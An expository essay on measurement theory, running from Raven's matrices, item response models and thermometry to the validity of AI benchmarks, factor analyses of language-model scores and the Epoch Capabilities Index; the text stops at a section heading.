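Each puzzle in Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used intelligence test, is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the test-taker chooses the missing picture from eight options. John Raven designed the puzzles from intuition and clinical experience. Later editors decided which puzzles to keep and how to order them by how many people got them wrong, without any theory of how people solve them.

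Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990) supplied such a theory in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*. In one of their sample puzzles, each row contains a diamond, a triangle and a square, as well as a dark line, a striped line and a clear line. The lines slant the same way within a row but differently from row to row. These three rules determine the answer, a square with a dark, slanting line. Five types of rule were enough to describe almost all the puzzles.

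The researchers recorded the eye movements of 12 students who thought aloud as they worked. All the students compared the pictures two at a time and found the rules one by one. A puzzle with more rules should therefore be harder, because the solver has to keep more partial results in mind. Across 32 puzzles, the number of rules, not counting those that keep something constant along a row, explained 57% of the variance in error rates. Goldhammer, Naumann and Greiff (2015) later tested 230 people and again found that the number of rules helped explain how hard a puzzle was.

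If the puzzles are hard because they require keeping track of goals, people who struggle with them should also struggle with other tasks that require it. Carpenter and colleagues tested this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They taught 45 students a strategy beforehand, so the students had to remember their place in it but didn't have to discover it. Errors on the two tests correlated 0.77. The researchers also wrote two programs, one that performed like the median student and one that performed like the best. The better program could find more abstract relations and manage more goals at once. The programs show that the proposed mechanism can produce such scores, though people might solve the puzzles some other way.

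Embretson added visual features to the theory, such as whether shapes overlap or look distorted. Two versions of her model explained 79% and 81% of the variance in difficulty on the advanced form of Raven's test, mostly through the features that concern rules. An equation with several features can easily fit a few dozen existing puzzles, so her results on new puzzles matter more. In a 1998 study, she used 30 designs to produce 150 puzzles, five per design, each with different shapes, and the same models predicted their difficulty nearly as well.

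A later analysis of 90 of these puzzles gave a formula for difficulty:

$$b = -2.142 + 0.715R + 0.784A - 0.748F - 0.373D.$$

Here $R$ is the number of rules, and $A$, $F$ and $D$ score the puzzle for abstract relations, fused shapes and distorted shapes. The chance that a person of ability $\theta$ solves it is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}},$$

where $a$ describes how sharply the puzzle separates stronger from weaker solvers. For a puzzle with three rules and none of the other features, $b$ is almost exactly 0, so a person of ability 0 has a 50% chance. A fourth rule raises $b$ to about 0.72. With the value of $a$ that Embretson's model predicts for such a puzzle, about 1.24, the chance falls to 29%. A test designer can work this out before anyone has seen the puzzle.

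The theory doesn't account for all the differences between the designs. On an index of fit that reaches 1 when every puzzle has its own estimates, the model with these features scored 0.74, while a model with separate estimates for each of the 30 designs scored 0.94.

A more serious gap is that explaining what makes some puzzles harder than others doesn't explain why some people are better at solving them. Unsworth (2005) points to studies in which the differences in difficulty between puzzles contributed little to the link between puzzle scores and working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a short time. If those findings hold, Carpenter and colleagues may be right about what makes a puzzle hard but wrong about some of what makes a person good at puzzles.

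Even so, a theory of the items can reveal things that total scores hide. Fox (2013) compared people born around 1940 with people born around 1990. The same total score meant different things for the two groups, because the older group had inferred more of the rules than younger people with that score.

### A formula for reading

Reading researchers have an equation that reportedly predicts difficulty even better. For each of 66 passages from a reading test, Jack Stenner and colleagues computed how common the words were, on average, and the logarithm of the average sentence length. MetaMetrics' *The Lexile Framework for Reading Development and Validity Evidence* (2022), a manual from the company behind the method, gives a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and observed difficulty, and 0.93 over nine tests. These correlations correspond to about 94% and 86% of the variance. Both include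 corrections for measurement error and for a narrow range of passages, which normally raise a correlation, so the uncorrected values were probably lower.

An editor who took the equation as advice would shorten every sentence. She might change "He stayed at home because he was ill" to "He stayed at home. He was ill." The equation would rate the new version as easier, but the reader now has to work out the connection. MetaMetrics concedes that sentence length is a good proxy for the demands that complex sentences make on short-term memory, not the underlying cause of difficulty, and cites evidence that shortening sentences can make a text harder. Mesmer, Hiebert and colleagues (2022) also found that the relationship between sentence length and comprehension changes with school grade and subject.

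The equation can still be useful. *Theoretical Prediction of Test Items* acknowledges that reading experts call it a "hopeless over-simplification", but argues that its predictions can replace observed difficulties without making measurements of readers less accurate. That may be all a librarian needs to sort ordinary books. The number of rules accounted for much less of the variance in the difficulty of the matrix puzzles, but it is the better explanation because when Embretson built puzzles with more rules, they did turn out harder.

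### Whether there is a quantity to measure

Embretson's formula adds 0.715 for every rule, whether it is the second or the fifth. This makes sense only if difficulty and ability are quantities, like length and mass. One length can be twice another, and the step from 2 metres to 3 is the same size as the step from 7 to 8. Some attributes, as far as anyone knows, have only an order. On the Mohs scale of hardness, a mineral with a higher number scratches one with a lower number, but that is no reason to think the steps between the numbers are equal.

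Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, argues that to measure an attribute, researchers must first show that it is a quantity and then find a procedure for estimating its size. He thinks psychologists skipped the first step. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, argues that psychometrics is pathological because the field accepted a central hypothesis without seriously testing it and then failed to notice. He partly blames a popular 1946 definition by the psychologist S. S. Stevens, under which assigning numerals to things according to rules counts as measurement, even when the numerals only label the shirts of a football team.

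If Michell is right, a test may still rank people correctly, but we cannot say that a rise from 40 to 50 is as large an improvement in ability as a rise from 80 to 90.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why psychometrics is not pathological*, reply that Michell's charge largely does not apply to item response models, the family that includes Embretson's formula. Such a model makes predictions about who will solve which items, and the data may contradict them. Michell objects that test-makers usually start with a large pool of items and throw out those that fit badly, and that anyone who does this for long enough can find items to fit almost any model, including one that assumes only an order.

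*In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement* points out that, with enough data, any proposed measure would fail a strict test of the hypothesis, because no answer to a test item depends on only one trait. Researchers would have to ask how far the data depart from the hypothesis and whether the departures matter for a given use. Michell's complaint still applies to anyone who compares the sizes of gains on a test without ever having asked these questions.

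### A test that picks up family income

Suppose a firm tests its applicants, and the scores predict success in the job quite well. The questions are about opera, skiing and foreign cities, which people from rich families tend to know about. People from rich families also do better in the job, because they bring in their parents' friends as clients. If family income correlates 0.7 with the scores and 0.7 with success, and nothing else connects the two, then scores correlate 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with success, which is high for a hiring test. Among applicants whose families have the same income, the correlation is zero.

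If the firm claims only that the scores predict success, Cronbach and Meehl would not object. They remark that an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, provided that a block test predicts something he does care about. But to claim that the test measures aptitude for the job, the firm also has to rule out rival interpretations of the scores. In Cronbach and Meehl's anxiety example, a negligible correlation with social class helped to rule one out. The strong correlation between the firm's test scores and income makes a rival interpretation likely.

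Borsboom and colleagues would reject the claim that the test measures aptitude, because differences in aptitude do not cause the differences in scores. By their definition, it is a valid test of family income, which sounds odd but is roughly true. Kane would ask the firm to write down its reasoning, which would expose the weak step from "knows about opera" to "is good at the job". Messick would also object to this use of the scores because the firm is turning people away for having poor parents.

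In Embretson's terms, the test has a useful nomothetic span, but its construct representation is wrong for a test of aptitude. This matters even to an employer who cares only about prediction. If the firm starts finding its clients through advertising, the parents' friends no longer help, and the correlation of 0.49 disappears. It also disappears if a tutor teaches the applicants about opera. For this reason, Cronbach and Meehl recommend checking whether coaching improves the scores without improving the performance they are supposed to reflect. If it does, the test is a poor measure.

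A correlation with income doesn't always discredit a test. Rich families may also buy better schooling, which may give their children skills that the job requires. A test of those skills could also correlate 0.7 with family income and still measure what the firm wants. To tell the two cases apart, the firm can compare applicants from equally rich families. Those applicants will still differ in skill, so a test of skill will still predict who succeeds, but the questions about opera will not.

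## The argument that benchmarks need an explanatory theory

The firm's test with questions about opera predicted success well until the firm changed how it found clients. Anyone who knew why the scores predicted success would have expected that change to make them less predictive. Some critics of AI benchmarks argue more generally that nobody can tell what a score implies about other tasks without knowing what produced the score. Several writers have made parts of this argument, but none gives it in exactly the form reconstructed below.

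1. A score supports a claim about untested tasks only if we know why the system scored as it did.
2. Knowing why requires a theory of the property that produces correct answers.
3. Most AI benchmarks have no such theory.
4. So their scores do not support claims about untested tasks.

An example shows the appeal of the first premise. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of competition mathematics problems. It may have worked out every solution, or the problems may have been in its training data (contamination). It may also have pieced the answers together from similar problems, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, according to *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. All three explanations fit the score, but they lead to different predictions. A model that memorised the answers may fail as soon as someone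 changes the numbers in a problem, and one that relies on similar problems may fail on an unfamiliar kind.

### Where the demand comes from

The physicist David Deutsch has argued for decades that prediction is no substitute for explanation. In *What Questions Have Disappeared?*, Deutsch (2001) complains that many fields have stopped asking "and why?" He imagines a study of 1,000 people, half of whom carry a certain gene. Of the 500 carriers, 499 behave in a certain way, and only one of the 500 others does. Guessing each person's behaviour from the gene would be right 998 times out of 1,000. Yet the result is consistent with the gene having no influence on the behaviour. For example, the behaviour may be eating with chopsticks, and the gene may be common in a region where everyone learns to do so.

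In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch calls research that skips this question "explanationless science". In one of his examples, researchers ask people how happy they are and treat the answers as measurements of happiness. But without a theory of what happiness is and how it affects the answers, they have measured only the answers. A woman who ticks a higher box than she did last year may be happier, or she may have come to expect less from life.

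Deutsch also thinks nobody can do entirely without explanations. In *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory* (2015), he points out that to test any prediction, a researcher must know which variables could spoil the test and which are harmless. That knowledge is already a small piece of explanatory theory. His history of the opposing views is less dependable. A review in *Physics Today* describes the treatment of 20th-century philosophy in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* as "close to caricature".

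None of this is about AI benchmarks. When Deutsch writes about AI, he asks whether anyone could test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can think as people do. In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *How to test for AGI?* (2021), he doubts that a test could detect thinking or disobedience. More recently, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he said he would be convinced if a future model solved the problem of quantum gravity and explained why it chose that problem and how it found the solution.

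Deutsch comes closer to discussing benchmarks in a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. If a programmer lists the explanations of dark matter that a program may output, none of them will be new, because the programmer had to create them first. This is a good objection to using an answer key to test for original thought. The objection is weaker when the scoring rule can accept a good answer that nobody had written down, as the software tests in SWE-bench Verified can. Deutsch's argument is about creativity, so he should not be credited with the general argument about benchmarks.

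In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji and colleagues object that the field treats a few influential benchmarks as measures of general progress in vision or language. The title refers to a *Sesame Street* children's book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, and the researchers compare the benchmarks to that museum. People chose the tasks in each benchmark, often for convenience, and there is no theoretical basis for assuming that these tasks represent all the others. Raji and colleagues recommend using benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks and not for claims of general ability.

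METR's "horizon length" rates a model by how long its tasks take people. In 2025 a critic objected that nobody has given a good reason to think this is a single property that a mind can have more or less of. Addressing 2,000 envelopes and finding the flaw in a proof may both take two days, but they are hard in different ways. The critic conceded that a measure can be useful without corresponding to any such property, since even an odd proxy may predict something important. On this view, a score might predict performance on other tasks even if nobody can say what it measures.

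### Benchmarks without theories

The third premise, that most AI benchmarks have no explanatory theory, is the least controversial. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that many used unclear definitions or weak methods of analysis. People who haven't clearly said what they are measuring are unlikely to have a theory of it, though the review didn't count theories. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models, but this is a separate failing, because such tests can show that the gap between two scores is larger than chance would produce without showing what either score measures.

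A clear definition wouldn't be enough either. A benchmark's designers could define long multiplication exactly and still not know which problems a model will get wrong, or why.

The lack of theory extends well beyond benchmarks. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that modern AI has advanced more through experiments and benchmark performance than through explanation. Researchers know some regularities, such as that more computing power tends to improve performance, but these typically hold only in settings close to those where researchers found them. The theory of gravity, by contrast, applies both to a stone on Earth and to the Moon. Nguyen finds that relatively few theories of deep learning, the method behind current AI models, extend reliably to very different settings.

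In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt agrees that benchmarks began with little more than common sense. Statistics textbooks told researchers to keep test items locked away, but researchers put them on the internet and competed on them for years. According to the usual theory, this should have ruined the results, so Hardt finds it puzzling that the benchmarks worked anyway.

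### Rankings that carry over

Image recognition is the best evidence against the first premise. During the 2010s, researchers competed to build programs that could name the object in a photograph, and compared the programs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Koyejo recounts in *Compass and certificate* that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet photographs, but the order of the models hardly changed.

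According to Hardt, models also rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, although the two benchmarks look very different. Researchers then built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data, to differ from ImageNet as much as they could make it in everything but size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Hardt concludes that rankings, rather than scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

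These researchers had no theory of what makes a program good at recognising objects, but the claim that a model with a higher ImageNet score would also do better on untested photographs was well supported and mostly true. Simple sampling can also support a claim about untested items. If a tester draws 500 items at random from a large pool and a model solves 70% of them, the tester can be fairly confident that it would solve between 66% and 74% of the pool. The first premise is therefore false if taken literally.

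But rankings carry over only under some conditions. Koyejo calls the ImageNet result a proof of possibility, not a theorem about benchmarks. The ranking of models held on a new, somewhat harder set of items for the same task. That doesn't show it would hold under contamination or under saturation, where the best models all score too high for the test to separate them. The ranking might also change if some developers trained their models for the test more than others did.

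Hardt has the same worry about language models. A worse model may rank first because it had more training relevant to the task, and outsiders usually don't know what a model was trained on. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them.

When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, the order of two models can depend on which other models are included, even if nobody trains models for the test. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks and orders models by their average rank. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 against B's 1.67. Then two weaker models enter. Both finish below A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third, so A drops to fourth place there. A's average rank is now 2 and B's is still 1.67, so B leads, although neither model's answers have changed.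 Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order at the top.

A defender of the argument can therefore adopt a weaker first premise, that applying a score to tasks that differ from the tested ones requires some reason to think the differences don't matter. A good track record can be such a reason, at least for the kinds of differences people have already tried. For horizon length, METR found that models had improved at similar rates on its tidier and messier tasks. But this track record covers only a limited range of messiness. None of those tasks scored above 8 on METR's 16-point messiness scale, and METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

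### Thermometers before a theory of heat

The history of the thermometer is a problem for the view that measurement must start with a theory. Cronbach and Meehl used it to defend their vague constructs. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang tells the story in much more detail and shows how much work early measurers had to do because they lacked a theory.

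Checking a mercury thermometer's accuracy involves a circular problem. The thermometer gives correct readings only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. To check that it does, someone must know the temperature at each step, which requires a thermometer that already works.

The first instruments avoided the problem by showing only whether one thing was warmer than another. Even so, people could use these instruments to correct the sense of touch they had first checked them against. If you keep one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both into lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but the instrument gives a single reading.

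To put numbers on a temperature scale, scientists needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Early proposals included melting butter and the heat of the human body. Boiling water was better, but its temperature varies with the air pressure and the vessel. In the 1770s a committee of Britain's Royal Society found that the temperature of the steam above the water was steadier, and recommended using that instead.

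Two fixed points still left the temperatures between them uncertain. If a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer agree at 0 and 100 degrees, the alcohol thermometer reads only about 44 when the mercury reads 50. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature, by requiring that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers disagreed at high temperatures because different kinds of glass expand differently. Air thermometers agreed well even when he filled them with air of different densities, so he preferred air.

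The theory came last, when William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature in terms of thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work. Physicists then used his definition to correct the air thermometer. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. At each stage, people use a standard they know is imperfect to build a better one, which may then correct the first.

Benchmark designers could use Regnault's test now, since it requires no theory of intelligence. Two test sets made by the same procedure should give a model the same score. ImageNet failed this test because the scores differed by 11 to 14 points. It would still have passed as an instrument for ranking models, like the earlier instruments that showed only which of two things was warmer. Koyejo similarly argues that a benchmark can be a good compass even if it is a bad thermometer.

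AI may not follow the same path, because it has few fixed points. Regnault could rely on steam at a given pressure having the same temperature in any laboratory, then or now. Human performance is the usual candidate for a fixed point in AI, but it depends on which people the tester hires and how well they know the work.

Benchmarks also change along with the models. Designers want items that current models sometimes fail, so they replace a benchmark when most models pass it. If scores then rise faster than before, the models may be improving faster, or the new items may better separate models that differ only slightly. Developers also train models on tasks like those in the tests, whereas the mercury in a thermometer can't be trained to give a better reading.

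These differences mean that nobody can count on repeated measurement to correct itself, as it did for temperature, though they don't prove that AI needs a theory first. Researchers would have to arrange for that correction, for example by keeping some old tests secret and unchanged and running every new model on both those tests and the current ones.

### Causes found without a general theory

The second premise also doesn't account for how engineers work. The tester who eliminated 12 failures by doubling the time limit knows why the model failed those tasks, and she didn't need a theory of programming ability to find out.

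Deutsch mentions a well-known example from physics. A few years before his paper, neutrinos, tiny particles that hardly interact with matter, appeared to travel faster than light, which would have contradicted general relativity. The only good explanation turned out to be a badly attached optical cable. The physicists needed to understand their equipment to find the fault, but they did not need a new theory of neutrinos.

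*Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that two methods are better than benchmarks for finding out whether a model's abilities generalise. One is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The other is testing with adversarial items, which are designed to make the model fail. For example, a tester might add an irrelevant sentence to a word problem that a model has solved. If the model now fails, its earlier success depended partly on the absence of distractions. The paper concludes that language models lack robust competence in many language and reasoning tasks. That conclusion is about models from early 2025 or before and may no longer hold, but a tester can make the same changes to test any new model.

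An engineer can therefore know why a model got a particular result without a theory of the property. But what she learns applies only to tasks like the ones she tested. Knowing that the time limit caused 12 failures helps her predict results on similar tasks with other time limits, but not whether the model can redesign a whole program. She also had to suspect the time limit before she could test it. With an explanatory theory, she could work out which other changes to try and what results to expect on tasks she hasn't run.

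### A score that means only itself

A more radical reply is that the score doesn't have to be evidence of anything else. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed operationalism, the view that a scientific concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it. On his account, the length of a room, measured with a ruler, and the distance to a star, measured with light, are strictly different concepts, even if it is convenient to use one word for both. In the same way, "70% on this benchmark with this harness" would mean only that the model got 70% on this benchmark with this harness.

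Operationalism is consistent, but anyone who holds it has to give up a lot. To an operationalist, Claude Opus 4.5's scores on SWE-bench Pro under two harnesses measure two different things, so it makes no sense to ask which is closer to the model's real ability. On this view, memorising the answers doesn't make a model's score wrong, because the score doesn't represent an ability separate from the result. Passing a software test is also all that "solving the item" means, so a test that rejects a correct patch isn't faulty, and METR would have had no reason to ask maintainers whether they would accept the patches.

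The operationalist makes no claims about untested tasks. She accepts the argument's conclusion but denies that it is a criticism. This would be reasonable if people used scores only to keep records, but companies publish them to persuade customers that a model will be useful in their own work.

It's also doubtful that anyone can stick to the operations alone. *Book Review: The Beginning of Infinity* quotes Deutsch's claim that "there is no such thing as a purely predictive, explanationless theory." His remark about variables that could spoil a test shows why. Suppose a tester wants to repeat a benchmark run exactly. The time of day will be different, and the server and some software versions may be too. The list of operations doesn't specify which of these differences would make the run a new operation, so she has to decide by thinking about what could affect the result.

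### What the score is for

How much explanation a benchmark score needs depends on how people use it. Koyejo uses an old distinction from the evaluation of educational programmes between formative evaluation, which helps people improve something while they are still working on it, and summative evaluation, which people use to judge whether the finished thing is good enough. A benchmark used formatively only has to guide improvement in roughly the right direction, but when it is used summatively, the level of the score has to mean something.

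Koyejo thinks much of the quarrel about benchmarks comes from confusing their use as a compass, which researchers rightly defend, with their use as a certificate, which critics rightly attack. He cites Raji and colleagues as the standard statement of the view that benchmarks are broken, and says such critics generalise from a narrow misuse. That seems a little unfair to Raji and colleagues, who were criticising the claim that a few benchmarks measure general progress.

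Choosing between two models for familiar work requires the least theory. A company that wants a model to answer customers' emails can draw 200 at random from last month's, have both models reply, and let its staff judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them. If one model does clearly better, it will probably do better next month too, as long as the emails stay much the same. The company doesn't need a theory of what makes a good reply, and it can switch models if it chooses wrong. A public benchmark is weaker evidence for this choice, because its tasks may differ from the company's and one of the models may have been trained for the benchmark.

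Researchers who are improving a model can also manage with a rough signal. If a benchmark misleads them, they may waste a training run, but Koyejo notes that the harm usually falls on the people who took the risk.

Claims about the rate of progress need more support than a ranking does. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 60%, 70% and 80% on a benchmark. Progress looks steady, because the score rose by 10 points each year. But the odds of solving an item, meaning successes divided by failures, went from 1.5 to 2.33 to 4. They rose by 0.83 in the first year and 1.67 in the second, so by this measure progress was twice as fast in the second year. Both calculations use the same results and rank the models the same way. We need a theory that connects ability to the chance of solving an item, and evidence that the theory is true, to decide which calculation shows how fast ability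 grew. Michell made the same complaint about psychology. Researchers can avoid the problem by counting something that matters in its own right, such as the share of customer emails that need no correction, but they then measure only the rate of progress on emails.

The need for an explanation is clearest when extrapolating to new kinds of task. Chang gives an example from thermometry. In the 1730s the explorer Johann Georg Gmelin recorded a temperature of −120 °F in Siberia with a mercury thermometer. It later became clear that the reading was far too low, because mercury freezes at about −38 °F and shrinks as it does so. No number of good readings in milder winters would have revealed the error; people had to learn what happens to mercury in extreme cold. Similarly, a model's record on tasks that take a person an hour may hold for tasks that take a day but fail for tasks that take a month,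 if the longer ones need something the shorter ones never tested. A fitted trend gives a prediction for the month-long tasks whether or not the record holds for them.

Safety assurances are even harder to justify. Choosing a model to write a company's emails requires a judgment about average performance on ordinary cases, whereas a developer who says that a model can't help someone build a weapon is making a claim about every way of using it, including ways that a determined person might invent later. A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge doesn't support this claim unless the testers know why the score was low. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but have failed because it lacked a tool or was poorly prompted, which someone else can easily fix.

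The people who rely on such an assurance are also in a worse position than the company with the emails. As Koyejo points out, a product team that distrusts a benchmark can try the system on a small scale before committing to it, but a regulator can't do this as easily, and people outside the company suffer if the assurance is wrong. Developers also have a reason to train their models to pass any test a rule mentions. A regulator who can't get a good explanation of the scores can instead require the company to release the system gradually and be able to withdraw it.

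## Whether many scores reveal one underlying capability

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the tasks seem to have little in common, such as mathematics, science questions and fixing code. Perhaps models differ in some general capability that affects all their scores. If so, researchers could estimate each model's level of that capability and use it to predict results on tasks nobody has run. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* cites a precedent in psychology, where researchers developed latent variable models to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test.

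### From correlations to a factor

In the hiring test example, the correlation between scores and success followed from how strongly each correlated with family income. A researcher using factor analysis works backwards. She knows only the correlations between the things she measured, and asks what unmeasured quantity, or factor, could have produced them.

With one factor, the equation for a model's score on benchmark $i$ is

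$$x_i = \lambda_i f + e_i .$$

Here $f$ is how much of the factor the model has, the loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the factor affects the score on benchmark $i$, and $e_i$ covers everything that affects that benchmark alone, such as an odd answer format. If the researcher rescales $f$ and all the scores to have a variance of 1, and the $e_i$ are uncorrelated with $f$ and with one another, the correlation between scores on benchmarks $i$ and $j$ should be $\lambda_i \lambda_j$.

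Suppose three benchmarks have pairwise correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on a single factor reproduce these exactly, but that is weak evidence for the factor, because three loadings can fit almost any three positive correlations. A fourth benchmark provides a test. If it correlates 0.54 with the first, its loading must be 0.6, so it should correlate 0.48 with the second and 0.42 with the third. If either correlation differs, one factor isn't enough.

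Real correlations between benchmark scores never exactly match those a factor model predicts. The researcher decides how many factors to allow, and software finds the loadings (how strongly each score depends on each factor) that come closest. To claim that models have a separate mathematical capability, she needs mathematics benchmarks to correlate more with each other than with other benchmarks, such as history quizzes. If all the benchmarks correlate equally with each other, she has evidence only for a general tendency to do well on benchmarks.

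### Three earlier attempts

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews three attempts to find such factors in language models. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 34 tasks and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). But 29 models are very few for such an analysis, and the fit was poor, at 0.70 on an index where the conventional minimum is 0.90.

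Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the 591 models left after removing near-duplicates from a list of 3,862. They expected to find the separate abilities that one theory of human intelligence distinguishes, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but that structure did not fit the data acceptably. Their best account had one factor covering reading, writing and specialised knowledge, and a general factor on which every benchmark loaded heavily and which explained 66% of the variance. They called this general factor "artificial general ability", after the general factor in human intelligence tests.

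Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) mainly wanted to predict scores. They analyzed the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture as much of the variation as possible. One sum captured about 80% of the variation, and three captured 97%. They then used these sums in place of model size to predict how stronger models would do on other tasks. These predictions were more accurate than those based on size or training computation.

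### Whether the factor is only size

Larger models do better at nearly everything, but these analyses did not include model size. Kearns suspected that the ability they identified was actually size.

To test this, Kearns used data from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models evaluated with the same harness. The data cover 4,395 models on 19 groups of multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human. The tasks include detecting sarcasm and identifying the shape that a piece of drawing code produces. The average rank correlation between pairs of groups was 0.64.

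Kearns compared three methods: ordinary factor analysis, the principal component analysis used by Ruan and colleagues, and a new method called the structured capabilities model. The new method changes factor analysis in two ways. Model size feeds into every factor, and scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve because they cannot go above 100% or far below chance.

Ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance. Model size accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. In the structured model, three sizeable factors replaced the dominant one, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. The largest mostly affected counting and simple parsing, the second affected tasks such as sarcasm and judging causes, and the third affected tasks that require tracking several steps. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory, a proxy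 for size, and that Ilić and Gignac's general ability is best explained the same way.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The structured model makes two changes at once, and either could have broken up the dominant factor. Kearns also ran a version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size, and its three largest factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve broke up the dominant factor. Including size improved the result on two standard criteria that reward fit and penalise complexity, but the version without size did slightly better on the measures of fit alone.

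Other results in the thesis also suggest that the factor is more than size. When Kearns subtracted from every score what size alone would predict, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. So among models of the same size, one that does better on one task still tends to do better on others. Besides, a larger model may do better because it has more of some real ability, just as older children score higher on vocabulary tests because they know more words.

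The second experiment tested prediction. Kearns withheld one task at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld task to estimate how it depended on those capabilities, and predicted the top 20%. On a rescaled score, the mean squared error averaged 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for size alone.

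The advantage of the structured model over principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but if the two methods were equally good, it would do better on at least 12 about 18% of the time. A single task accounted for about 70% of the difference in the averages. Size alone did worse than both methods on every task, which suggests that the main component doesn't only reflect size.

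Kearns's better argument against Ruan and colleagues' method is that principal component analysis has no error term, so if a benchmark's odd format lowers some models' scores, the method counts this as a difference in capability. That is a good reason to prefer factor analysis, even if the experiment doesn't show much benefit from it.

Another problem is that the correlations describe the models on the leaderboard, which are not a random sample. Ilić and Gignac discarded most of their models as redundant, but Kearns left out only those with missing results, so many of the 4,395 models are presumably closely related. Kearns also warns that developers may publish only models that did well in private tests.

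### One number for models that took different tests

Factor analysis is easiest when every model has a score on every benchmark. But old models usually haven't been tested on the newest benchmarks, and new models score near 100% on the old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Its solution to the problem of missing scores became the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI now calculates from 41 benchmarks.

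The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who sat different exams. The formula is

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha(C - D)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ is its steepness. Embretson's formula for matrix puzzles has the same form, with a person in place of the model and a single puzzle in place of the benchmark. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. With $\alpha = 1$, a model whose capability is 2 units above the difficulty should score 88%, and one that is 1 unit below should score 27%.

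These differences allow comparisons between models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 88% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one, both with $\alpha = 1$. The new benchmark is then 3 units harder. Model B took only the new one and scored 50%, so it is 1 unit more capable than A and should score about 95% on the old benchmark. Real scores are noisy and steepness varies, so a computer searches for the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ that best fit all the scores together.

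The formula does not fix the scale's zero point or unit. GPT-5's capability was originally 2.65. Epoch later rescaled the scores to set GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates steepness with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. WeirdML, which tests machine-learning tasks, has a steepness of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has 0.21. When a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark separates models of similar capability better, but over a narrower range.

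One number per model fits the scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variance on average. But Ho and colleagues found that several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Greg Burnham of Epoch analyzed nearly the same data and found a second component that reflects strength at coding combined with weakness at vision and mathematics, which he called "Claudiness".

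Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from the scores of models tested on it, whereas Embretson calculated a puzzle's difficulty from its features. Epoch's index therefore can't predict how hard a new benchmark will be or explain why an old one is hard.

### An order without distances

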